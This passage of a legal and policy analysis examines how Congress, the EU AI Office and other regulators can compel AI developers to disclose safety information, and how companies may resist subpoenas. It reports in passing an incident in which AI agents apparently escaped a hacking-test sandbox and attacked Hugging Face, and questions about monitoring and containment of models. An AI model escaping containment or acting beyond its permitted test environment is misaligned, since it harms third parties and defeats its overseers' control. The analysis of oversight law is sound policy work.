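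Blumenthal and Casar both objected to the terms on which OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate the breach. Blumenthal wrote that the investigators had received data on a single week. Casar wrote that they had six days of supervised access and could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July. On either account, the investigators could not trace the agents' activity back to May.

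### What letters achieve without compulsion

A letter's questions are public even when the company does not answer them. Casar's August list identified figures that OpenAI had not disclosed, and his September response recorded which ones it still would not give. Reporters and state lawyers can use such a record without further action by Congress.

Investigators can also compare a written reply with later evidence. In August the House Democrats asked OpenAI about warnings before the breach. Constantin reports that they raised the subject again in an October letter, after The New York Times reported that two employees had told executives, months earlier, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives had reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The Democrats pointed out that OpenAI's August reply did not mention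 these warnings. If the newspaper's account is right, the omission is revealing, though OpenAI left the question unanswered rather than denying that anyone gave a warning.

The legal risk of a false answer depends on who asked. Knowingly making a materially false statement in a committee's investigation is a federal crime, even if the statement isn't made under oath. That law covers Hawley's inquiry if he is acting under his subcommittee's authority, but it probably does not cover a reply to a group of minority members. A company that publishes a misleading answer could still face a consumer-protection case.

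Commitments are useful for a similar reason. An attorney general can later treat a broken public promise as evidence of deception. Members have had little success in getting them so far. According to Casar, OpenAI's August reply did not address whether it would guarantee that such a breach could not happen again or hold off on self-improving AI until it had adequate safeguards. The October letter asked OpenAI for another commitment, not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. In 2024 Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, had objected to OpenAI contracts under which departing employees could lose vested shares for criticising the company.

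Letters can also become the basis for subpoenas when control of Congress changes. The law firm Covington made this point about Democrats' requests in general in its February forecast, *Democratic investigations agenda is coming into focus* (2026). *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027. Casar already sits on the House Oversight Committee. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, so his inquiry will need a Democratic chair's support to continue with any power.

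Congress can act quickly on a demand when the majority party supports it. In August Casar and 18 colleagues asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call AI chief executives to testify, but Johnson and the Republican chairs controlled the schedule. Republicans were also worried, however, about whether Nvidia's products were reaching China. Three House committees arranged to question the chipmaker's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 1 December in a transcribed interview, in which staff question a witness privately and keep a full record. The Senate Banking Committee scheduled a hearing for 3 December.

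### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal have also proposed a permanent alternative to these letters, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill, introduced in September 2025, would create a programme in the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI systems. Developers would have to submit information before deploying a system, and the department would collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control, according to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Sen. Blumenthal, 2026).

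The bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53, but requires much more of developers. The department could require a developer to provide code, training data and model weights. A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. The programme would also test models, so officials would not have to rely entirely on the developer's documents. The department is a plausible choice for this work because its national laboratories already handle classified research on nuclear weapons.

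Opponents of mandatory review have influential support. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman told Congress in June to fund AI testing rather than require approval of models. Johnson, who met him, favoured a "light touch" framework. President Trump has warned that too much action could hold back American companies in competition with China. Another objection to the bill is that a government store of several companies' model weights would be an extremely attractive target for spies. The department might get most of the benefit by testing models on the developers' own computers.

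The bill had not become law by September 2026, when Blumenthal cited it as an example of the oversight that OpenAI needed. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. They might also reconsider its emphasis on deployment, which could leave out models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach.

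## Information powers outside the United States

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model for leaving its questions unanswered or giving misleading answers. The Commission can do this without a court order, and a developer that wants the fine overturned has to go to court. In the United States, a company that ignores a subpoena usually pays nothing until a judge has ordered it to comply. Britain and Australia have given regulators powers over online services comparable to the Commission's, and China makes companies file a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public.

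### What the Commission can demand under the AI Act

The European Commission normally begins by asking for documents. According to its *Article 91*, an annotated copy of one provision of the AI Act, the Commission can request the records that the Act already requires a developer to keep, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer is complying. The required records cover how the developer trained and tested the model and, for a model with systemic risk, how it assessed and reduced that risk. The additional information could include incident logs, earlier drafts or staff messages, but each item must be relevant to a duty in the Act. This power is narrower than Alabama's order to OpenAI, which covered anything that "relates to" the Hugging Face breach.

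A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For example, a request about the breach might cite Article 91, give its purpose as checking how OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of its models, and ask for all monitoring alerts from the hacking tests between May and July. The Act does not specify how long the company must be given to answer. The company's lawyers may write the answer, but the company remains fully responsible for it.

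The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting information. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Act also created a panel of up to 60 independent experts, and one third of its members can ask the Commission to question a developer. The AI Office may refuse the panel's request.

If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access through a programming interface and to source code. Procedural rules adopted in July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, go much further. Officials may ask for the model's weights,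 the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging of their tests, so the company could not learn which abilities worried them.

Such tests can't show what managers knew about a model in June, so an investigation of an incident still depends on documents.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for breaking the Act's safety rules, ignoring a request, answering it misleadingly and refusing access to a model. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

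The Commission generally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Each new request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. In an urgent case, the Commission can act before opening formal proceedings and can order a company to keep a model off the market if there appears to be an infringement.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

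The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" and included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers in the EU, found the AI Office very cooperative before August.

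Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the safety questions, but said some developers received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

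In EU competition cases, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request without being fined, although it can be fined for a false answer. The AI Act does not make this distinction, so a company that doesn't answer could in principle be penalised without a second request. Euractiv reports that in practice the Commission can follow an unanswered request with another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too.

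By October, Virkkunen was naming companies. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic and sent binding requests to several Chinese firms. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 9 October, the scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Virkkunen told the panel that day that the Commission's questions on security included whether models ran in environments they could not escape.

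The two companies may have received two sets of questions rather than one. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests to October and reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that the Commission wanted more detail about the summer's breaches and about whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. Virkkunen had not mentioned those subjects to Euractiv in August.

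Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The Commission had not opened them by 6 December, and the decision might not come until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The replies are not public.

The Commission can already request documents and test models, so a formal investigation would not greatly change what it can ask for. An investigation would be a step towards a fine, and would eventually give the companies the right to see the evidence against them. The AI Office may have more trouble finding staff to review the information than obtaining it. Before the powers took effect, it had about 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

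### Whether the Act covers internal tests

The incidents at both companies happened during tests, and the AI Act has an exemption for research. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the inquiry raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Several lawyers think it does not.

Their argument has a clear basis in the Act's text. Article 2(8), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, in a copy published by Springlex (2024), also excludes models used for research before they reach the market. If the Act does not apply to the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had no duties under the Act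 when it tested that model. The Commission would then have no compliance to assess, and so no basis for its questions.

The exemption was also deliberate. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its rules, says the exemption is meant to respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research, as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu. In its general guide to the Act, which OpenAI's lawyers would certainly quote, the European Commission tells companies that research and development before release is "not subject to this regulation".

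The Commission's best reply is that the exemption ends when a model goes on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran some of the agents, was already on sale, so a test of it, even with its safeguards switched off, was not "prior to" its release.

Bloomberg's sources argued more broadly that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act covers risks from developing a model as well as from using it, so a developer that could not contain its models in July may have assessed those risks badly for the models it already sells. Under this argument, the research model itself would not have to fall under the Act, because the breach would be evidence of how the company manages its products.

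A third reply concerns models that staff use in their own work. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a developer that builds a model into its own AI system can be treated as having placed the model on the market once it puts that system into service. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act could therefore cover an unreleased model that employees use to write code. This reply is less useful in the Hugging Face case, where the research model was being tested. The Act's definition of putting a system into service for a company's own use also refers to use in the Union, so OpenAI could answer that its researchers were working in California.

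The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI planned a test in a sandbox, so the weakest argument against the exemption is probably that the agents attacked a real company.

The exemption seems more likely to protect the companies from a fine for the breach than from questions about it. Officials cannot decide whether a test was exempt until they know which models took part, whether those models were on sale and what staff used them for. Both companies sell models that the Act covers, and the Commission can ask for anything it needs to assess their compliance. OpenAI also appears to have accepted that the Act had some relevance, since Euractiv reported that the company had notified the EU of the hack under the Act.

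Timing also makes it easier for the Commission to fine OpenAI for a misleading reply sent in the autumn than for an earlier breach, because OpenAI could object that the breach came before the Commission's powers took effect.

### Risk assessments from large online platforms

The EU had already tried a different method on social media. The strictest rules in its Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess every year how they could spread illegal content or harm elections, children, public health or fundamental rights, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They send the full report to the Commission and a national regulator.

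An independent auditor then examines the platform's compliance. Within three months of receiving the audit, the platform must publish its risk assessment, its measures to reduce the risks, and the audit report. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but must give regulators its reasons. The first platforms had to make their assessments in August 2023, and the public first saw them in November 2024. Platforms must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request, so officials can compare a finished assessment with the studies behind it.

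In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app whose rewards programme gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends, in France and Spain. The European Commission was concerned that the programme could be addictive, especially for children, and on 17 April it gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the risk assessment it should have made before the launch. TikTok missed the deadline. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings, gave the company one more day and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok sent the assessment on 23 April and suspended the rewards itself the next day. In August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently.

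The Commission got the document within a week because it asked for one specific report that the law required TikTok to have. Failing to write the report would also have been an infringement. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered broad practices such as security and monitoring, where an incomplete answer is much harder to prove.

### Britain, Australia and China

Britain's Online Safety Act requires websites and apps on which people share content to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal material. Services had to finish their first assessments by 16 March 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can order a company to hand over its assessment or any other information Ofcom needs for its work under the Act. It can also require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the response, and that manager can face prosecution if the company fails to comply.

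In April 2025 Ofcom ordered 4chan, an American message board, to send its risk assessment. 4chan did not reply, and later ignored a request for its worldwide revenue. In October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days if it still did not answer. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, and its lawyer argued that the regulator's notices created no legal obligations in the United States. The fine established that 4chan had broken British law, but it did not get Ofcom the assessment.

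Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has used a similar power on AI companies. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to the companies behind four companion chatbots: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. The notices required them to explain how they protected children from sexually explicit conversations and from content encouraging suicide or self-harm. A company that does not answer risks a penalty of up to A$825,000 a day. But collecting a penalty can be slow. eSafety questioned Twitter, now X, about child sexual abuse material in February 2023 and fined it A$610,500 that October for failing to answer properly. X argued that the duty to answer ended when Twitter merged into a new company, and a court did not reject that argument until October 2024.

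Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under official technical guidance from 2024, developers were to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and check that the model answered at least 90% of a sample of 1,000 acceptably. Most of the dangers listed in the guidance concern a model's output, including content that the government considers politically harmful. Officials can also ask about training data and how the algorithm works. The rules do not cover a model that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, a gap much like the one left by Europe's research exemption.

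### Speed, penalties, secrecy and foreign companies

| Regime | When the regulator gets the information | Maximum penalty for a missing or bad answer | What the public sees | Leverage over foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | By the deadline in each request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Usually nothing until a decision | Fines and restrictions on EU sales |
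| EU Digital Services Act | Every year, and on request | 1% of worldwide turnover | An edited version of the assessment, months later | Fines and, in extreme cases, suspension of the service |
| Britain's Online Safety Act | By the deadline in each notice | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | Mainly Ofcom's enforcement decisions | Fines, and court orders against payment firms or internet providers |
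| Australia's Online Safety Act | By the deadline in each notice | A$825,000 a day | Often a summary of the answers by eSafety | Penalties that a court may have to enforce |
| China's generative AI rules | Before public release | Suspension or no permission to launch | The names of registered services | Blocking the service |

China's method is the fastest for releases only, because a company that wants to launch has a strong incentive to file promptly. A regulator that wants the records of an incident has to ask for them afterwards, and the Commission was still reading OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers almost five months after the Hugging Face breach.

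The size of the penalty for withholding information matters less than how it compares with the penalty for the underlying conduct. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform can be fined up to 6% of turnover for breaking its main duties but only up to 1% for hiding evidence from investigators, so a company might hide evidence to avoid the larger fine. The AI Act removes this advantage by setting the same maximum for both. Actual fines may be lower, though, and the Commission has not yet fined a developer for an inadequate response to an information request.

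Secrecy probably makes companies more willing to give the AI Office detailed answers. The July rules keep business secrets confidential and let the Commission restrict the full versions of one company's documents to outside lawyers and experts when it uses them in a case against another. But researchers and customers cannot compare what a company told the AI Office with what it told the public. An edited public version, as under the Digital Services Act, would allow some of that comparison without exposing a model's weaknesses to attackers.

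All these regulators have legal powers over foreign companies, but their leverage depends on what a company would lose by ignoring them. 4chan had no office in Britain and little to lose there. OpenAI and Anthropic have many European customers, so they have good reason to answer the Commission even when it asks about work done in California. The Chinese developers that received requests may be harder to compel. A developer that offers its model as a free download and earns nothing in Europe could ignore both the questions and the fine, and the Commission would have difficulty removing copies that Europeans already had.

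## Grounds on which a company can refuse or withhold

A frontier developer with offices and customers in the United States can't ignore an American demand the way 4chan ignored Ofcom, so its lawyers look for legal grounds to refuse or narrow it. Most of those grounds protect only a limited set of documents or delay disclosure. A successful free speech challenge could go further and stop a state from enforcing a reporting law at all.

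### Scope, burden and a state's reach

American courts give investigators wide latitude to demand records. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to show the Labor Department their records, arguing that the department first had to prove that federal wage law covered them. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the department needed the records partly to determine whether the law applied. In *Morton Salt*, the Court set out the test that judges still apply to agencies' demands: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant. State courts generally give their attorneys general similar latitude.

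An internal risk assessment about whether agents could escape a hacking test would easily be relevant to whether OpenAI misled customers about safety. OpenAI could object that a break-in at another company is not a consumer matter, but a judge would probably tell it to raise that defence in a lawsuit instead. Alabama's request for all materials on every past test of advanced hacking is easier to challenge, but judges usually narrow an overbroad request and leave the rest of the subpoena in force.

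A company can also object that complying would be too great a burden. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that companies must expect some burden and can escape a subpoena on this ground only by showing that it would seriously disrupt their normal business. That is hard for an AI developer to show. Anthropic used Claude to help search hundreds of millions of transcripts for its own review, and a judge who knew that would want the company to explain why it couldn't do a similar search for the government. Lawyers would still have to check the results for privileged material, so a company that objects may at least get more time.

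A company cannot withhold a document on the ground that it would incriminate the company. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that corporations have no right against self-incrimination. Under *Braswell v. United States* (1988), an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate the employee.

Alabama addressed its subpoena to an office in San Francisco, which raises the question of whether the state's power extends that far. In *Ford Motor v. Montana* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed state courts to hear claims against an out-of-state company if the claims relate to its business in the state. OpenAI has customers in Alabama, and a claim that it misled them about safety relates to that business. The connection is weaker for an unreleased model that attacked a company elsewhere, so Alabama would have to link the breach to OpenAI's public promises.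 If OpenAI defied an Alabama judge, the state might need a California court's help to enforce the order.

OpenAI might also argue that Alabama is regulating research in California. That argument has been much weaker since *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California rule on pork merely because it affected farms in other states. A demand for records also interferes less with research than a rule on how to conduct it.

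#### Taking a state subpoena to federal court

Federal judges used to turn away many challenges to state subpoenas, reasoning that a subpoena does no harm until a state court enforces it. The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning on 29 April 2026 in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded the names, addresses and employers of donors to a religious non-profit that counsels pregnant women. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) explains that all nine justices found an immediate injury because the demand alone could deter people from donating. The Court decided only that First Choice could sue, and did not rule on whether the subpoena was lawful. The U.S. Supreme Court's formal judgment, *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026), returned the case to the appeals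 court.

The ruling in *First Choice* gives AI companies a stronger bargaining position on some requests. It applies most clearly to Alabama's demand for the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a concern about model testing, since staff may keep quiet if they expect the state to receive their names. But the donors in *First Choice* were exercising a well-established right to associate for a cause, whereas an engineer who reports a fault to a manager is doing a job. OpenAI would also be less credible as a defender of its safety staff after firing three of them in October.

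The ruling probably changes little for test logs and risk assessments. Barnes & Thornburg's *Supreme Court Paves the Way for State Investigatory Subpoena Challenges* advises companies that they still need facts showing concrete harm, overbreadth or poor tailoring. A federal judge may also decline to intervene if a state has already asked its own courts to enforce a subpoena.

### Lawyers' advice and ordinary safety work

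Lawyer-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers had sent managers a questionnaire about payments to foreign officials, and the federal tax agency demanded the answers. The Supreme Court held that privilege protected the answers, whatever the employee's rank. The underlying facts were not privileged, so the tax officials could still ask the managers what they had paid.

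If an engineer tells a company lawyer that an agent reached the internet during a test, the conversation is privileged, but the engineer must still describe what happened if an investigator questions them under oath. The transcripts of the agent's commands are not privileged, because the test produced them before anyone asked for legal advice, and copying a lawyer on an email about them does not change that.

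Attorney-client privilege does not cover most internal risk assessments, because companies write them to decide whether to train, use or release a model. Courts disagree about documents that mix business and legal advice. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, asks whether legal advice was the primary purpose (*In re Grand Jury*, 2021). The D.C. Circuit asks only whether legal advice was one of the significant purposes, which protects more documents (*In re Kellogg Brown & Root*, 2014). The Supreme Court agreed to review the Ninth Circuit case but dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding it.

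A related rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. The protection is weaker than privilege for factual material, which an opponent can obtain by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Courts very rarely order disclosure of the lawyers' own opinions.

The closest comparisons come from data breaches. After hackers stole customer records from the bank Capital One in 2019, its law firm had the security company Mandiant investigate, and the bank claimed that Mandiant's report was work product. A federal judge ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing it. The bank had already been paying Mandiant for the same kind of work and would have needed a report even if nobody had sued. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators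 and its accountant. The retailer Target had run two investigations of its own breach, one to work out what had happened for business purposes and another to help its lawyers prepare for lawsuits. Because Target had kept the two separate, a court in 2015 largely protected the work done for the lawyers.

SB 53 makes it harder for developers to use Target's method for routine assessments. A large developer has to follow its published safety framework, so it would have to write any assessment the framework requires even if no one sued. It therefore can't plausibly claim that it wrote the assessment for a lawsuit.

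#### Research that lawyers commission

A company may be able to withhold a study that its lawyers commissioned, for example by asking outside experts whether a model's failures might make the company liable. Privilege can cover experts whose help a lawyer needs in order to give advice, and work-product protection may cover their results if a lawsuit is likely. The state would have to argue about the study's purpose, based on who proposed it, which budget funded it and whether engineers used the findings to change the model. A study that went straight to the safety team would look like ordinary research, even if a lawyer had commissioned it.

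Even if the company wins that argument, the state may be able to get the facts another way. It can question the people who ran the tests about what they saw or, if the company has deleted the model, argue that it needs the results because nobody can repeat the tests. If the company tells a court in its defence that its lawyers' review found the safeguards adequate, it will usually have to let the other side see the review.

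#### The crime-fraud exception

Privilege does not cover advice that a client uses to commit or continue a crime or fraud. This exception depends on the client's intent, so it can apply even if the lawyer is innocent. Under *United States v. Zolin* (1989), a judge can read disputed documents in private if there is enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that they may reveal a crime or fraud. Ordering the company to hand them over requires stronger evidence. In civil cases, the Ninth Circuit requires proof that the exception more likely than not applies.

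Judges have applied the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege to tobacco companies in Minnesota and to Meta in Washington, D.C. For an AI developer, whether the exception applied would depend on how the company used the legal advice. Suppressing research isn't enough by itself. A lawyer may properly tell researchers to remove an exaggerated sentence from a risk assessment, or advise a company that it has no duty to publish a study. The exception might apply if the company asked for help removing a true finding so that its sworn answer to a subpoena would mislead the state.

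### Showing privileged documents to one authority

A developer might choose to give the FTC its lawyers' account of a breach, hoping for lenient treatment. Customers, investors and other governments could then demand the same document. Courts disagree about whether a document stays privileged against everyone else after a company has shown it to one regulator.

In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), the appeals court for several midwestern states let Diversified withhold a report from a company that was suing it, even though Diversified had already given the report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, in response to a subpoena. A law firm had written the report after investigating whether Diversified had paid bribes. The court reasoned that if giving such a report to a regulator waived attorney-client privilege against everyone else, businesses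 would be discouraged from hiring outside lawyers to investigate wrongdoing.

Most other federal appeals courts have rejected this approach. The Ninth Circuit did so in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), a dispute over the rights to Superman. A lawyer had given privileged documents to federal prosecutors, who promised not to pass them on. The court held that this disclosure ended the privilege towards everyone, despite the promise. It reasoned that privilege exists to encourage clients to be candid with their lawyers, and that helping clients cooperate with the government is a different aim, which Congress can pursue.

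OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in the Ninth Circuit, where giving a privileged report to a regulator can waive the privilege, so their lawyers will probably refuse to hand one over. The companies can offer a factual account instead, which is often what the regulator needs most. Sharing the legal analysis with an outside evaluator such as METR would carry a similar risk.

Legislators could remove much of this difficulty. Since 2006, federal law has let banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege towards others. A 2022 California law on children's online safety included a similar rule for risk assessments that companies had to give the attorney general. SB 53 has no such rule. Adding one would have very little downside for the state, since it would not force any company to hand over privileged material.

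### Trade secrets and takings

The Institute for Law & AI defines a trade secret broadly as information that a company has kept from competitors and that gives it an advantage because it is secret. Parts of a risk assessment may well qualify, such as a method for testing a model or the share of computing power that goes to each project. But trade secrets have no absolute privilege in American courts. A judge normally orders the company to hand over the material and limits who may read it, sometimes to the other side's lawyers and experts.

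Trade secrets seldom justify refusing a subpoena, but they do justify asking for confidentiality. The company should get the confidentiality terms in writing before it hands anything over, because a subpoena may not include any. The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena to OpenAI, for example, included none.

A company has a stronger argument when the government intends to publish the secret. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data in order to sell pesticides. From 1972 to 1978, federal law promised to keep trade secrets in such data confidential, so publishing trade secrets submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 the law allowed disclosure, so a company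 that submitted data could not reasonably have expected secrecy.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand. The state could publish the lists if it thought this might reduce risks to public health. The companies had spent heavily to protect their recipes, and the court found that the law could destroy the recipes' value without compensation. It rejected the argument that Massachusetts could demand the secrets as a condition of selling a legal product in the state.

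SB 53 seems fairly safe from this objection. Its summaries of internal use are confidential, and developers can remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. If California later released the summaries, developers could compare their position to Monsanto's during the years when the law promised it secrecy. A new law could instead warn developers in advance that the state would publish their safety findings. The Supreme Court strengthened the case for such a law in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it described *Monsanto* as a decision about health and safety information on hazardous products. A state would argue that frontier models are hazardous products, as pesticides are, and developers would answer that the state was seeking information about how they build their models.

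xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried the takings argument against AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Unlike SB 53, AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the law as modest on its face, but thought the case worth following for its constitutional arguments. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continued. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the judge accepted that training data could be a trade secret, but xAI had not shown that its own data was unusually sensitive. A company that wants to withhold part of a risk assessment should expect to give specific reasons too.

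### Free speech and compelled reports

The First Amendment protects a right not to speak as well as a right to speak, and American courts extend it to companies. How strictly a judge reviews a disclosure law depends on what it makes the company say. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards:

- **Zauderer review** is the most lenient. It comes from a 1985 case in which Ohio required a lawyer who advertised "no legal fees" for unsuccessful cases to mention that clients might still owe court costs. The disclosure must be factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome.
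- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from *Central Hudson* (1980), also applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **Strict scrutiny** applies to most other compelled speech. The state must have a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it rarely wins.

Drafters of AI reporting laws are worried about two Ninth Circuit decisions from 2024. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned California's 2022 children's law, which required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a California requirement that social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court applied strict scrutiny in both cases and sided with the companies. In its view, California was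 making them give opinions on contested subjects and, in *NetChoice*, was also using them to censor lawful speech.

California pointed out in *NetChoice* that the assessments would remain confidential. The judges replied that the First Amendment can apply even when a company has to speak only to the government. SB 53's most important filing is also confidential, but under this reasoning confidentiality alone may not protect the requirement from a First Amendment challenge.

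Later rulings have been more favorable to laws that require companies to disclose facts. In October 2025, a federal judge in New York applied the lenient *Zauderer* standard and dismissed a challenge to a state law that makes shops tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In xAI's case, Judge Jesus Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny to AB 2013 and decided that the required information could help people choose between AI models. He doubted that a summary of the training data would be useless to every customer, but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win once the court had more evidence. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

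xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California told the court in July that the law covered "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state on this point. It argued in a brief, described in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

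The Ninth Circuit's most informative recent decision is a climate case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. On 9 November 2026, a divided panel let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It found that requiring reports on emissions by suppliers and customers, or on the financial risks that climate change poses to a company, was probably unconstitutional. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the majority's view that risk reports make companies answer a "speculative and contested policy question". Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) notes that the judges distinguished predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm from records of past emissions. The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court still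 has to decide the merits.

#### How far the rulings reach SB 53

These decisions threaten some parts of SB 53 much more than others. The duty to report a critical safety incident looks secure, because an incident report, like a record of past emissions, mainly describes what happened in the company's own operations. The safety framework requirement is also fairly easy to defend. The judges in *X Corp.* suggested that a state may require a company to disclose its existing policies, and SB 53 lets each developer set its own danger thresholds.

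The published summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are more open to legal challenge because they contain predictions, and people disagree strongly about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some of the risk also depends on what people outside the company do with the model, just as a company's supply-chain emissions depend on its suppliers. California would answer that the summaries describe the developer's own product and so help customers decide whether to buy it. A developer reporting that its model can help someone make a virus is giving a test result, and the state has not dictated its opinion on the politics of AI.

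The confidential summaries of internal use may be the hardest to defend as commercial speech, because they can concern a model that nobody outside the company can buy, and neither customers nor investors read them. *NetChoice* could therefore lead to the odd result that the filing that reveals least to the public has the weakest constitutional basis. The state's best answer may be the phrase "any assessment", which otherwise weakens the law. If a company has to summarise only assessments it has already made, California is asking for existing conclusions and is not making the company form an opinion.

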